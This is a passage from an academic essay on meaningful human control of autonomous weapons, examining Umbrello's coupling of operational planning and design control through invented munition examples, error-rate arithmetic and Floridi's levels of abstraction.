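- The system's actions have explicit links to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, developed the properties through discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and software that screens job applicants. It did not test the properties on weapons.

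The bounded domain matters most for a weapon that operates without supervision. Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which automated driving is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed a "moral operational design domain" that also covers what a system ought to do. The radar-hunting munition, for example, may be able to find and hit a radar beside a civilian airfield, but its moral domain would exclude that area.

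Designers first have to define the domain. They list the objects and relationships that the system may encounter, then use earlier cases, interviews and workshops to learn which moral considerations apply. Next, they have to keep the system inside that domain. They can program a geographical boundary, known as a geofence. They can also borrow "envelope protection" from aviation, in which software blocks any pilot command that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits.

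Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues considered probabilistic guarantees on a system's outcomes, but warned that these might not hold in the real world. They expected the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred, because moral considerations are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. They therefore wanted people to decide when a system should leave its domain and whether to use AI there.

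A car's driver can judge an unclear case, but nobody can do so for a munition that has lost its communications link. Its designers would need to set a strict boundary well inside the blurred one and accept that the munition will not attack some lawful targets.

The other properties also rule out some designs. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopted a rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A crew with two seconds to veto an attack has the authority to stop it but hardly the ability, so designers should not count on that crew to bear the responsibility. Compatible representations between the officer and the weapon would prevent the officer from believing that a munition avoids all civilian radars when its software excludes only those on a list. To link actions to decisions, developers would record who set the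 threshold for recognising a target and who approved it. The group acknowledged that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

### From an intention to a test

Designers can use value sensitive design to identify which considerations are relevant to the domain. According to Calvert, it also helps them resolve conflicts between stakeholders' values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on this tradition because ethical aims can still change a technology while engineers are designing it.

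The people with a stake in a weapon include commanders, operators, military lawyers and the civilians who live where armed forces will use it. A design team can interview the first three groups, but may not know which country the civilians will be in.

Engineers then turn the results into something they can build and check. The table follows one intention through this process, with invented figures.

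| Stage | Example for a radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|
| Intention | Destroy the enemy's air-defence radars without harming civilians |
| Requirement | Attack only radars that belong to air-defence batteries, and do not attack in cases of doubt |
| Specification | Attack only if the signal matches a listed military radar and a camera detects a missile launcher within 200 metres |
| Test | Fly the munition against military radars, similar civilian radars, decoys and batteries beside houses, and count the wrong attacks |

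Each stage is easier to check than the one before, but some of the intention can be lost between stages. The specification does not mention civilians, so a battery parked beside houses still meets it, and the munition would attack. If the testers include such a battery, they will discover the omission, and the engineers can add a minimum distance from buildings. Otherwise, the munition may pass every test and still fail to do what the commander intended.

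Calvert's framework, one of several broader ones offered in 2025, sets out nine principles and groups the people involved by their distance from the technology. Users and remote supervisors are closest, then designers and trainers, then governments, regulators and society. The framework adds feedback, so that designers and regulators can change a system after seeing how it performs, and users and software can learn from experience. It also adds redundancy, a backup in case control fails, which Calvert says the earlier theory lacked. He and colleagues had previously developed a score for how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise meaningful control. But that score concerns tracing, and Calvert's framework leaves out the technical design of tracking.

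Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, divide decisions between people and software according to risk. Software may handle routine tasks, such as data entry, on its own, and people supervise it in moderately risky tasks, such as content moderation. In high-risk uses, such as deploying autonomous weapons, software only supports a person who makes the final decision, and that decision must actually change the outcome. If "final decision" means approving each target, this rule excludes autonomous weapons.

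*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command and control, is more useful to a weapons designer. It draws on a list by Boutin and Woodcock, who want people to define and validate a system's rules of use and the objectives, targets and restrictions of its mission. An engineer can read the list as inputs that a weapon must accept, but the paper does not explain how to make software follow a restriction such as "avoid civilians".

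### Whose reasons count?

Commanders, operators and lawmakers may want different things from the same weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons, but doesn't specify whose. A weapon that did not respond to its operator could still meet the condition if it responded well enough to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. They acknowledged that people who accept the condition may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a particular system meets it.

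Devitt recounts a case from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* where such a choice matters. A young girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although an autonomous weapon might legally have targeted her. The law can permit an attack without requiring it, so a weapon that followed the law could still kill someone every soldier present wanted to spare.

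People can also be wrong about their reasons. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that move a person to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a village, believing it is empty, but a family has returned. The commander's belief is part of a motivating reason to attack, while the family's presence is a normative reason not to, even though the commander does not know about it.

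*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument that systems must track normative reasons, because a system that responds only to what motivates its user is not under meaningful control. Guidance control supports this reading. Drug addicts have strong motivating reasons to take drugs, but they lack control because they cannot act on their good reasons to stop. Still, many writers on tracking, including Umbrello in some of his work, have described it as responding to people's intentions or plans.

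Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example is hard to reconcile with the normative reading. They thought that a weapon used in a deliberately unlawful attack satisfied the tracking condition because it served the commander's reasons, even though those reasons were wrong. Under the normative reading, the weapon does not satisfy the condition, because only normative reasons count.

An engineer has to decide whether a weapon should track motivating or normative reasons, because the choice affects the design. A weapon that tracks motivating reasons carries out the commander's orders, even when the commander is mistaken or malicious. To track normative reasons, it must sometimes block an order, which requires software that can detect what the commander has missed. Designers can build in limited blocks, such as one on strikes near listed hospitals, but a weapon that could reliably detect every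 good reason not to attack would be far harder to build.

The normative reading also makes it harder to tell from tracking alone who is in control. The family's presence is a reason against the attack for the commander, the operator and the programmer alike. A weapon that responds to it is responding to a reason all three share, so the tracing condition is needed to identify who is answerable.

### Reasons and their proxies

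Sensors cannot directly detect that an object is a lawful target, so an autonomous weapon responds to measurable proxies for people's reasons. It may therefore respond to a feature that only happens to accompany the target, as in Kwik's story of the tanks and the weather. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs.

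A thermometer responds to temperature through the expansion of mercury, and people trust this proxy because the two vary together. A proxy in a weapon can work equally well if it varies with what it stands for wherever people use the weapon. On the open sea, high speed towards a ship is a good proxy for an attack, but it is less good near an airport. Designers therefore have another reason to define a narrow domain, since they can choose one where the proxy is reliable.

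People can also compensate for the limits of a weapon's sensors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to apply to the whole system, including its users. If a commander sends the radar-hunting munition only to areas without civilian radars, the commander and the munition together may track a reason that the munition's antenna cannot detect.

Unlike snow, an enemy can study a proxy and deliberately make it unreliable. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who relies on a data feed to see whether civilians are near a target. The enemy has replaced the feed with false images of civilians, and by coincidence real civilians are walking past. The soldier correctly believes that civilians are there, but she would believe this even if the street were empty, so she does not know it. Similarly, an enemy who learned that the munition looks for a launcher beside a radar could place a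 dummy launcher at an airfield.

The proxy objection is therefore strongest where the same appearance can go with a different moral status, as with soldiers who may be surrendering.

### Testing a learned system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, but they give no procedure for showing this. Engineers can read the rule that triggers an attack in conventional software, whereas machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues noted that even the programmer may find such software's decisions difficult to explain and predict. Engineers then have to rely heavily on tests.

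Testers need many trials to show that a weapon rarely makes wrong attacks. If it makes one with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a wrong attack, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

Even this result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. The wolf classifier could have passed 3,000 tests on photographs with the same pattern of snow. Tracking concerns what a system would do in many different circumstances, and testers can try only some of them. Narrowing the domain reduces how many they have to cover, but in war the enemy can influence which circumstances the weapon encounters.

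A weapon may also change after its tests. Calvert counts learning from experience as a way to improve control, but a weapon that keeps learning is no longer the one that passed testing and legal review. Freezing the software prevents this, but the surroundings can still change. If civilians start driving a type of truck that previously only the army used, a target profile based on that truck becomes less reliable.

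Learned software may also make tracing difficult. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if nobody can understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. This is stricter than the original wording, which requires a person to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects. An officer might learn those from extensive tests without knowing how the software works internally, but would then understand the weapon's capabilities only within the conditions that the tests represent.

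Calvert reports that engineers lack established methods for finding and correcting both the wrong actions that autonomous systems take and the necessary actions they fail to take. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines the human side of control by combining drivers' own sense of control over partially automated cars with measurements of their behaviour. Weapons testers could study operators in the same way, which might reveal people who feel in control but react too late. The testers would still have to check separately whether the weapon recognises its targets.

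*White paper* (2026), a plan for transferring civilian research to defence, calls meaningful human control a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It schedules validation for 2029 and 2030, when defence agencies would have real operators test ways to override, intervene in and abort a system's actions under realistic mission conditions. It also warns that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect. If the radar-hunting munition showed its operator only a map position and an abort button, the operator could not tell an air-defence battery from an airfield, however reliably the button worked.

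## How is coupling the two levels meant to work?

Umbrello wants armed forces and weapon makers to organise an exchange of information between planners and engineers throughout a weapon's life. Planners and commanders tell engineers what they intend to do and what the law requires of them, and engineers build the weapon to suit. Engineers tell planners what the finished weapon can and cannot do, and planners choose and restrict it accordingly. For example, if a radar-hunting munition mistakes some civilian radars for military ones, engineers can reduce the mistakes only if they know which radars it will meet, and a staff officer can keep it away from the civilian radars it confuses only if the officer knows which those are. Umbrello argues that if both groups do this well, even a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can be under meaningful human control.

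### A weapon as part of a larger system

Umbrello takes his common frame from systems theory, the study of how the parts of complex wholes affect one another. A system is a set of parts that vary together, such as a cell, a company or an air force. It has a structure and a purpose, and responds to its surroundings. A change in one part can alter how the others behave. The whole can also do things that no part does alone, and theorists call this emergent behaviour.

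Both kinds of control involve networks of this sort. The many people on a targeting staff limit one another's decisions, as in Ekelhof's air strike. A weapon's history links programmers, manufacturers, officers and states, any of whom may matter to the tracking and tracing conditions. Umbrello therefore treats the munition, its makers and its users as one larger system. For example, if engineers lengthen the munition's flight time, it will pass more civilian radars. Planners will then have to raise their estimate of civilian harm, and the commander may no longer be able to launch it lawfully.

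Systems engineering, which developed in defence, puts this way of thinking into practice. Its practitioners manage a product from the first statement of the client's needs until it leaves service, designing the parts and checking that they work together. Umbrello links this practice to value sensitive design. He also lists tools that could help engineers model people and machinery together, including simulations and reliability analysis, but he does not apply any of them to a weapon in the paper.

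Whether operational and design control fit together depends on what planners and engineers tell each other. Describing both as networks does not show that they fit, because almost any two activities can be described that way.

### What planners tell engineers

In Umbrello's account, the operational level "feeds down" into design by supplying norms, objectives and intentions. The norms include the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when its members may fire. He wants the people who plan operations, who normally choose among finished weapons, to join the design team and help choose a weapon's features. He also objects to makers building and marketing an autonomous weapon as a stand-alone product, and accepts that his proposal would mean a closer partnership between armed forces and industry.

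A planner could tell the munition's engineers which radars the enemy operates, how close to houses its crews park, how soon a battery moves after switching on its radar, and whether jamming is likely to cut the link to the operator. If the engineers know that crews park near houses, they can include a minimum distance from houses in the first specification rather than discover during testing that it is missing.

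According to the Modern War Institute, human control is meaningful only if it affects the system's behaviour. A planner who attends every team meeting has exercised no control over the munition if their warning about houses never changes the software or how people use it.

Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, his doctoral thesis, tried to show how a team might turn norms into requirements. The team collects values from the law of armed conflict, from general principles for AI, and from the people involved in the particular project. It then works from each value to a norm, and from the norm to something engineers can build or check. He traces the legal duty of distinction through the principle of avoiding harm to three requirements:

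- engineers validate the software's model
- testers try to fool it, a practice called adversarial testing
- the team monitors the software in use, in case the conditions it learned from have changed

For the munition, adversarial testing might mean setting up decoy radars, and monitoring might reveal that the enemy has changed its signals. But the three requirements would suit almost any machine-learning product. They do not specify an acceptable error rate, a kind of place to avoid or a type of radar to exclude, which a planner is meant to supply.

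One passage in the thesis is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. Umbrello suggests that designers of aerial weapons may not need to prioritize discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets, because staff already deal with this in the pre-mission briefing. That works for a bomb with fixed coordinates, but a munition that searches for its own target has to do much of the discriminating itself, so its engineers have to treat discrimination as a central requirement.

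### What engineers tell planners

Planners can choose a weapon for a mission only if it has the right capabilities. They already compare range, accuracy and explosive power. Umbrello wants them to also consider how well a weapon responds to the relevant people's moral reasons, and to treat this as a basic part of weaponeering. A planner comparing two munitions would then ask how often each mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, and in what conditions.

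Planners must not choose a weapon that does not respond well enough. A "not" is missing from the printed paper, so the text describes such a weapon as under human control, although the next sentence calls it unfit for use. The thesis corrects the error. Umbrello adds that deploying such a weapon would be unlawful, but he treats meaningful human control as a philosophical standard and does not show that every weapon that falls short of it breaks a legal rule.

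A weapon that passes this check may still be unsuitable for a particular mission. Staff should not launch a munition with an excellent test record if they have no recent information about the radars in the area. Under Umbrello's proposal, a failure at either level is a reason not to launch.

Engineers need a format for reporting a weapon's limits, and one candidate is the moral operational design domain that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. Carmakers use such a domain to describe physical conditions, such as the type of road, and how the car should interact with pedestrians. A munition's domain might describe terrain, radar types, and how civilians and enemy crews are likely to behave around the radars.

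In his thesis, Umbrello asks designers and users to cooperate closely enough to leave no "epistemic gaps" between them. No team could fully achieve this, because engineers do not know everything about their own weapon, but they can tell users what they have not tested. A planner who knows that a munition has not been tested against weather radars can keep it away from them, so the dangerous gaps are the ones neither group has noticed.

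Makers may be reluctant to report such gaps. Umbrello counts a firm's economic interests among the reasons the design process should consider, and expects good engineering and regulation to settle any conflict between those interests and the law. But a firm that admits its munition is untested near airports may lose a sale to a competitor that says nothing. Armed forces that depend on the maker's account would need to check it themselves.

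### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A single munition searches an area for a mobile air-defence battery. The area also contains civilian emitters, such as airport and weather radars, and the munition passes all of them unless it attacks one first. For each civilian emitter it passes, there is a probability *p* that it attacks by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes *N* emitters without attacking any is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of a wrongful attack is therefore:

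1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.005 and 40 emitters, this is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent.

| Situation | Civilian emitters | Error rate per emitter | Chance of a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search area | 40 | 0.005 | About 18 per cent |
| Smaller search area | 10 | 0.005 | About 5 per cent |
| Smaller area, unfamiliar type of emitter | 10 | 0.05 | About 40 per cent |

The error rate comes from the design level, where engineers influence it by building the software that recognises radars, and testers measure it. The number of emitters comes from the operational level, where intelligence staff count them and planners draw the search area. Both numbers are needed to work out the risk. Even an error rate of one in 200 leads to a wrongful attack in nearly one flight out of five when there are 40 emitters to pass.

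The planners reduce the risk from 18 to 5 per cent by shrinking the area, without changing the weapon. In the last row, the ten emitters in the smaller area are of a new type that the testers never tried, and the munition makes ten times as many mistakes with them. If the staff rely on the rate in the manual, they will believe the risk is 5 per cent when it is 40. Even if only two of the ten emitters are new, the risk rises to about 13 per cent.

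The engineers therefore have to give the staff both the figure of 0.005 and the list of emitter types it is based on. The staff have to compare the list with the emitters they find in the area and tell the engineers about any type that is missing. Until the engineers have tested a missing type, the error rate for that type is unknown, and the safest course is to keep the munition away from it.

Planners and engineers can also work backwards from the risk that a commander will accept. CNAS (2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, says that design, testing and training should help ensure that weapons do not pose "unacceptable risk". Engineers cannot determine by testing how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that commanders accept a 5 per cent risk of a wrongful attack per flight. If planners expect the munition to pass 40 emitters, the engineers need an error rate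 of about 0.0013 per emitter or lower. To be 95 per cent confident that the munition meets this rate, testers would need roughly 2,300 independent trials without a wrongful attack. If planners can guarantee that it will pass no more than ten emitters, the required rate rises to about 0.005, and testers would need only about 600 such trials.

This promise makes the munition cheaper to develop, but later commanders have to keep it. If the manual states only that the munition meets the 5 per cent limit, an officer might send it into an area with 40 emitters, which would expose civilians to more than three times the risk its designers allowed for. The manual therefore has to state the assumption behind the limit too.

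Errors may not be independent. If all ten emitters are the same model, the software may misread every one of them or none, so the staff do not face ten separate chances of a mistake. Munitions with the same software may also repeat one another's errors. If one munition hits an airport radar by mistake, a second sent after it is more likely to do the same than the formula suggests. An average error rate does not show which errors tend to occur together, so engineers would have to tell planners.

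### Between delivery and launch

Years may pass between a planner advising the engineers and an officer launching the weapon. By then, the planner may have retired, and the war may be in a country nobody had in mind. Umbrello asks the team to consider a weapon's whole life, but his paper does not describe how an officer prepares a finished weapon for a particular mission.

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, divide the life cycle of military AI into governance, design, development and operation. The people at each stage guide those at the next and learn from their experience. For example, legislators set rules that designers must follow, and may revise them if designers or operators encounter problems.

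Umbrello's design level includes both design and development. Designers decide how the system should behave, and developers build it. Heijnen and colleagues separated the two because, if the specification is vague, a programmer may have to decide how a moral value affects the system's behaviour without the authority or information to do so. For instance, someone writing the munition's software might choose how closely a signal must match before the munition attacks. That choice affects the error rate that the planners rely on, though they had no part in it.

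Heijnen and colleagues also found that the debate often neglects the stage between development and operation, when people set a system up for a specific deployment. They may enter its goals and restrictions, or give its users extra training. The smaller search area in the worked example depends on this stage, because an officer has to enter its boundary correctly and check that the munition's list of civilian emitters is up to date. Heijnen and colleagues reported that methods to support this stage were lacking.

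Their example is an invented military base in a city, where attackers disguise car bombs as ordinary traffic. The base commander has authorised rapid-fire guns that can shoot automatically within a set zone once a guard gives the order. Before the guns enter service, a legal review leads to requirements for the guard's controls and for what the guns do if something fails. Once the guns are in service, staff monitor incidents and use them to improve training, the design or even the rules. The example shows where information should go, but it is not evidence that armed forces can get it there. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledged that the willing and open cooperation they rely on is rare in practice.

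New information also takes longer to change a design than to change a mission. An intelligence officer who notices a new weather radar in the morning can have it excluded from the search area by the afternoon. Engineers may need weeks or months to collect its signal, change the software and repeat the tests. Until then, only the planners can protect the people near it, so a coupled system still needs staff who are willing to cancel a mission.

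### Is "full" autonomy then unproblematic?

Umbrello warns against separating the two levels. If designers do not know how the weapon will be used, he writes, design is "impotent" and the weapon may be recalcitrant, meaning that it behaves in ways people did not intend. Military staff who do not understand the design have an opaque tool and may choose it when they should not. The unfamiliar radars in the worked example illustrate both problems, because the engineers did not know that the munition would encounter them and the staff did not know that the manual's error rate did not cover them.

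From the need for coupling, he moves to a stronger conclusion about "full" autonomy, the ability to select and attack targets without human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Military planning limits what any soldier or weapon does on a mission.
2. No weapon is therefore fully autonomous in the sense of choosing its own purposes. He cites a remark by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that there are no fully autonomous soldiers either.
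3. Within the limits of the plan, good design can make a weapon respond to the reasons of the relevant people.
4. If both the planning and the design are adequate, people have meaningful control over the weapon, even when it selects and attacks targets by itself.
5. Full autonomy is therefore not a problem in itself, and more autonomy may even increase control.

He does not recommend building such weapons. He also leaves aside other objections to them, such as the claim that they violate human dignity.

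The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks. A soldier understands an order not to cross a river and can usually be expected to obey it. A munition stays on one side of the river only if engineers have given it working navigation equipment and software that keeps it within the boundary. Planning constrains a weapon only if the weapon keeps to the plan, which depends largely on its design. The first step of the argument therefore already assumes some of the design success that the third step is supposed to add.

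Some limits do not depend on software. If the munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for half an hour, it cannot get more than about 50 kilometres from its launcher without help from the wind, even if its navigation fails. But this limit is very loose, because a circle with that radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, over 300 times the area of a square search zone five kilometres wide. A planner who doubts the software could load less fuel, or launch from a place where everything within range is open sea.

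Umbrello recognises that a recalcitrant weapon can undermine control even when people have planned its mission properly. His conclusion holds only "as long as the strict conditions are met" at both levels. With that condition, the conclusion is hard to dispute, because a weapon that responds to the right reasons, and is used well by people who understand it, is under meaningful control by his definition. But many supporters of a ban doubt that engineers can build such a weapon, or that armed forces will use it only where it works, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

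His thesis blurs this condition when it says that aerial autonomous weapons are "de facto" under meaningful human control once the levels are coupled. Coupling can mean a procedure, in which planners advise engineers and engineers report limits to planners, or the intended result, a weapon that does what those people had good reason to want. Only the result would justify calling the weapon controlled, because a team can follow the procedure conscientiously and still build a munition that mistakes an airport for a battery.

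The argument does show that a weapon can be under control even if no person approves each target. For example, requiring a sailor to approve each shot from a ship's gun on the open sea would not necessarily serve the crew better.

### Ground systems in changing situations

Umbrello identifies autonomous weapons that have to deal with changing situations, especially on the ground, as one notable limit to his approach. A ground vehicle may meet people and objects its planners did not foresee, even inside the area they chose. It operates close to its targets, receives more detailed information about them and has to make more decisions. He concedes that operational control may not be enough for such a weapon, but thinks design may still provide enough control. In his view, engineers should make the vehicle respond to as many of the relevant people's moral reasons as possible, including those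 of a commander who accompanies or supervises it. In the thesis he adds that the commander might monitor it continually.

He takes earlier work from TNO as a model for how to do this. Elands, Huizing and colleagues argued in 2019 that nobody can write a rule for every situation a weapon will meet, and that rules may conflict. They proposed giving the weapon a goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes by how well they serve several goals at once. Legislators would set the legal and ethical goals, and the commander would add the mission's goals. The weapon would estimate the results of each possible action and choose the one with the best score.

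In a hypothetical case, a ground vehicle finds an enemy battery near a road. Destroying the battery is worth 10 points. If the vehicle attacks now, it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.05. If it waits for the road to clear, it has a 50 per cent chance of success and no civilians will die. If legislators deduct 50 points for each expected death, attacking scores 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 and waiting scores 5, so the vehicle attacks. If they deduct 100 points, attacking scores 4 and waiting still scores 5, so the vehicle waits.

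The formula makes the moral choice visible, since legislators have to write down how they weigh civilian lives against military gains and the public can criticise the number. It also lets the vehicle handle combinations of circumstances that nobody listed in advance. But the vehicle first has to recognise any civilians on the road. If it mistakes them for soldiers, it can make the wrong decision even with the right weights. Such errors are more likely when situations change, and a goal function doesn't prevent them.

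Elands and colleagues also give the commander a direct role. The system explains its chosen course of action, which the commander can approve or veto, and the commander or an operator can abort the mission later. If the commander has to approve each attack, the vehicle is no longer an autonomous weapon. If they approve only a general course of action, the situation may change before the vehicle fires. Continual monitoring might help, but the control would then come from a person watching the weapon, whereas Umbrello set out to show that it could come from planning and design.

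Anyone who intervenes against the goal function may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. This might deter careless interference, but also an officer who has noticed a family the sensors missed. Elands and colleagues said their claims had yet to be validated and proposed research to test them.

Umbrello also mentions a related idea from *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, by Aliman, Kester and colleagues. To keep advanced systems aligned with human values, they propose separating a system's goals, which people specify, from its ability to solve problems, which engineers build. A commander could then change the goals without asking engineers to rewrite the rest of the software. The separation cannot be complete in a weapon, though, because a goal that mentions civilians is useful only if engineers have built sensors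 and software that can recognise them.

His reply therefore leaves the limit largely in place. Better design would help a ground weapon, but he turned to design because planners could not foresee what the weapon would encounter, and designers have the same difficulty.

The limit also affects more weapons than he suggests. In the thesis, Umbrello applies his conclusion to certain aerial weapons, partly because they are further from their targets and staff can assess discrimination and proportionality beforehand. He bases this view of planning on a strike on a fixed compound, as described by Ekelhof. But some aerial weapons, such as a loitering munition that searches a valley for vehicles, are launched without planners knowing what they will find. Planners can study the small zone covered by a ground weapon such as a gun at the gate of a base, although they cannot know in advance which cars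 will enter it.

The more things a weapon might encounter that nobody has assessed, the less its planners can decide before launch, whether it flies or drives. Umbrello suggests that states that want to ban some autonomous weapons should treat aerial, ground and naval systems differently, though he worries that very specific categories would be easy to evade. His own reasoning more closely supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, and on what it may encounter while searching.

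## Are the two levels really levels of abstraction?

Umbrello uses the term "levels of abstraction" without defining it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already given it a precise definition inspired by methods in computer science. If operational and design control are levels in their sense, coupling them means stating how the quantities that planners work with depend on those that engineers work with. Much of Umbrello's article better fits a looser meaning, in which the levels are stages in a weapon's life, each run by different people. Armed forces would couple the levels differently depending on which meaning they adopted.

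### Floridi's method

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, start from typed variables, each of which is a name together with the set of values it can take. A typed variable becomes an "observable" once someone states which feature of a system it represents. In their example, researchers in Oxford and Rome both define a variable *h* that takes rational numbers, but the Oxford researcher uses it for a person's height in feet and the Rome researcher for height in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, so a value of 6 represents a tall person's height in feet but an impossible height in metres.

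A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone buying wine might use the maker, vintage and price, while someone tasting it uses colour, acidity and bouquet. Both levels are legitimate, but the buyer's observables are not enough to answer a question about acidity.

Some combinations of values never occur. For example, the four traffic lights at a crossing are never all green together if they work properly. The system's "behaviour" at that level is the condition that specifies which combinations can occur.

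Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), defines a gradient of abstractions as several levels, each with its behaviour, plus stated relations between their observables. For example, one level describes a traffic light by its colour, which is red, amber or green. A second describes it by wavelength, which is a positive number. For each colour *c*, the relation between them is:

colour = *c* if and only if λ*c* ≤ wavelength ≤ λ*c*′

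Here λ*c* and λ*c*′ are the shortest and longest wavelengths that people see as that colour. This gradient is "nested" because every wavelength the light can show belongs to exactly one colour and every colour has at least one wavelength. The second level describes the same light in more detail.

A gradient is "disjoint" if its levels share no observables and no relations connect them. In Floridi's chess example, someone who could see only the columns of the board, or only the rows, would find the game almost random, but every move can be recovered from the two views together. Many pairs of levels are neither nested nor disjoint. In a description of a house's services, for example, the electrical level overlaps with the plumbing level, but neither is a more detailed version of the other.

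### One munition at two levels

The radar-hunting munition can be described with observables like these:

| Level | Observable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Search area | Any region on the map |
| Operational | Time | Minutes since launch |
| Operational | Target type | Military radar, civilian radar |
| Operational | Expected harm | Expected number of civilian deaths |
| Design | Sensor reading | Frequency and pulse pattern of a signal |
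| Design | Classifier score | 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with a listed military radar |
| Design | Threshold | 0 to 1 |
| Design | Abort rule | Continue, break off |

At the operational level, the commander wants a behaviour in which the munition attacks only military radars, inside the area and before the time limit. At the design level, engineers program it to attack only if the score reaches the threshold and the abort rule allows it to continue. To connect target type with the score in the way that Floridi connects colour with wavelength, this relation would have to hold for every radar the munition meets:

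target type = military radar if and only if score ≥ threshold

The relation for the traffic light is true because people use colour words for those bands of wavelength. Engineers have to make the munition's relation true, and they may not be able to. Suppose they set the threshold at 0.9 and test the software on 1,000 signals from military radars and 1,000 from civilian ones. If 950 of the military signals and 5 of the civilian ones reach the threshold, the relation is false. Raising the threshold to 0.97 might reduce the civilian signals to 1, but it would also reduce the military signals to 800, and the relation would still be false.

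The two levels are therefore not nested. Nesting requires each detailed observation to correspond to only one abstract observation, and a score of 0.93 may come from either type of radar.

Floridi also has a weaker condition that applies to every gradient. The behaviour at the more detailed level must imply the behaviour at the more abstract level, once the abstract behaviour is translated into the detailed observables. Under his definition of translation, a score satisfies "the target is a military radar" if some military radar could produce that score. A score of 0.93 passes this test even when the signal comes from an airport. Floridi acknowledges that the consistency conditions are "in general quite weak". A commander needs to know that only a military radar would produce the score, or at least how often something else does.

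Planners and engineers can repair the relation by using probabilities. Floridi allows an observable to be a function, so planners can use the probability *q* that the munition attacks a radar of type *t* when it meets one:

*q*(*t*) = the probability that a signal from a radar of type *t* scores at or above the threshold

With the threshold at 0.9, the test gives an estimated error rate of 0.005 for civilian radars. If the area contains eight of them, and a strike on any one would kill four people on average, the expected number of deaths from mistaken attacks is about 8 × 0.005 × 4 = 0.16. As in the earlier worked example, only the error rate comes from the design level. The munition's software has no variable for the number of civilian radars in the area or the number of people a strike would kill.

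The two levels overlap. Umbrello describes the operational level as "higher, or meta-", but in Floridi's usage a higher level contains less detail. Planners are higher in the chain of command than the munition's software, but they also know about details such as houses and roads that the software does not take into account.

### Two descriptions of one weapon

On one reading of Umbrello, planners and engineers describe the same weapon with different observables, and coupling means stating how those observables are related. This reading takes the term "levels of abstraction" literally, and it helps explain how a weapon can be autonomous and yet carry out someone else's plan. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), argue that whether something counts as an autonomous agent depends on the level at which people describe it. Planners who say the munition carries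 out an order to search an area and engineers who say it selects its own target can both be right.

The same method exposes a weakness in Umbrello's argument about "full" autonomy. Floridi recommends naming the level because people make mistakes when they change levels mid-argument. In response to the worry that a weapon chooses its own targets, Umbrello points out that military planning limits every weapon and soldier. But planning limits the area, time and type of target, while the worry is about which object the munition will hit within those limits. Floridi also holds that some levels suit a purpose better than others, since people can compare levels by how well they explain and predict. Someone who wants to predict whether the munition will hit an airport needs to know how its software scores the airport's radar.

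Moral verdicts can change with the level too. Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold on the chosen observables, and evil if any action violates it. A munition that attacks only when the score reaches 0.9 is good by the engineers' threshold. If one of the radars it attacked belonged to an airport, the same munition is evil by a threshold that forbids attacks on civilian radars, and most people would care that the radar was civilian.

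A more basic difficulty is that both levels have to describe the same system, but Umbrello's operational level is largely about an organisation and his design level is largely about a machine. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff addresses where a weapon system begins and ends. She imagines an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses threats, picks a missile and fires it. In her view, the autonomous weapon is the whole system, including the airframe, sensors, recognition software and communications, not just the missile.

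Umbrello can reply that both of his levels describe the larger system of makers, users and weapons that he takes from systems theory. But it is unclear whether anyone could write down the observables of such a system. Floridi did not know whether his method works for every complex system, and gave society as an example of one where it might not.

In practice, this reading requires planners and engineers to write a shared document that lists each observable, its possible values, what it represents and how it relates to observables at the other level. The document could reveal disagreements like the one between feet and metres. For example, an engineer may use "military radar" to mean a model built for armed forces, while a commander may use it to mean a radar that the enemy is using to fight. If a civilian airport operates an old military model, the engineer's software will classify it as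 military and the commander will want to spare it, although both use the same two words for the possible values.

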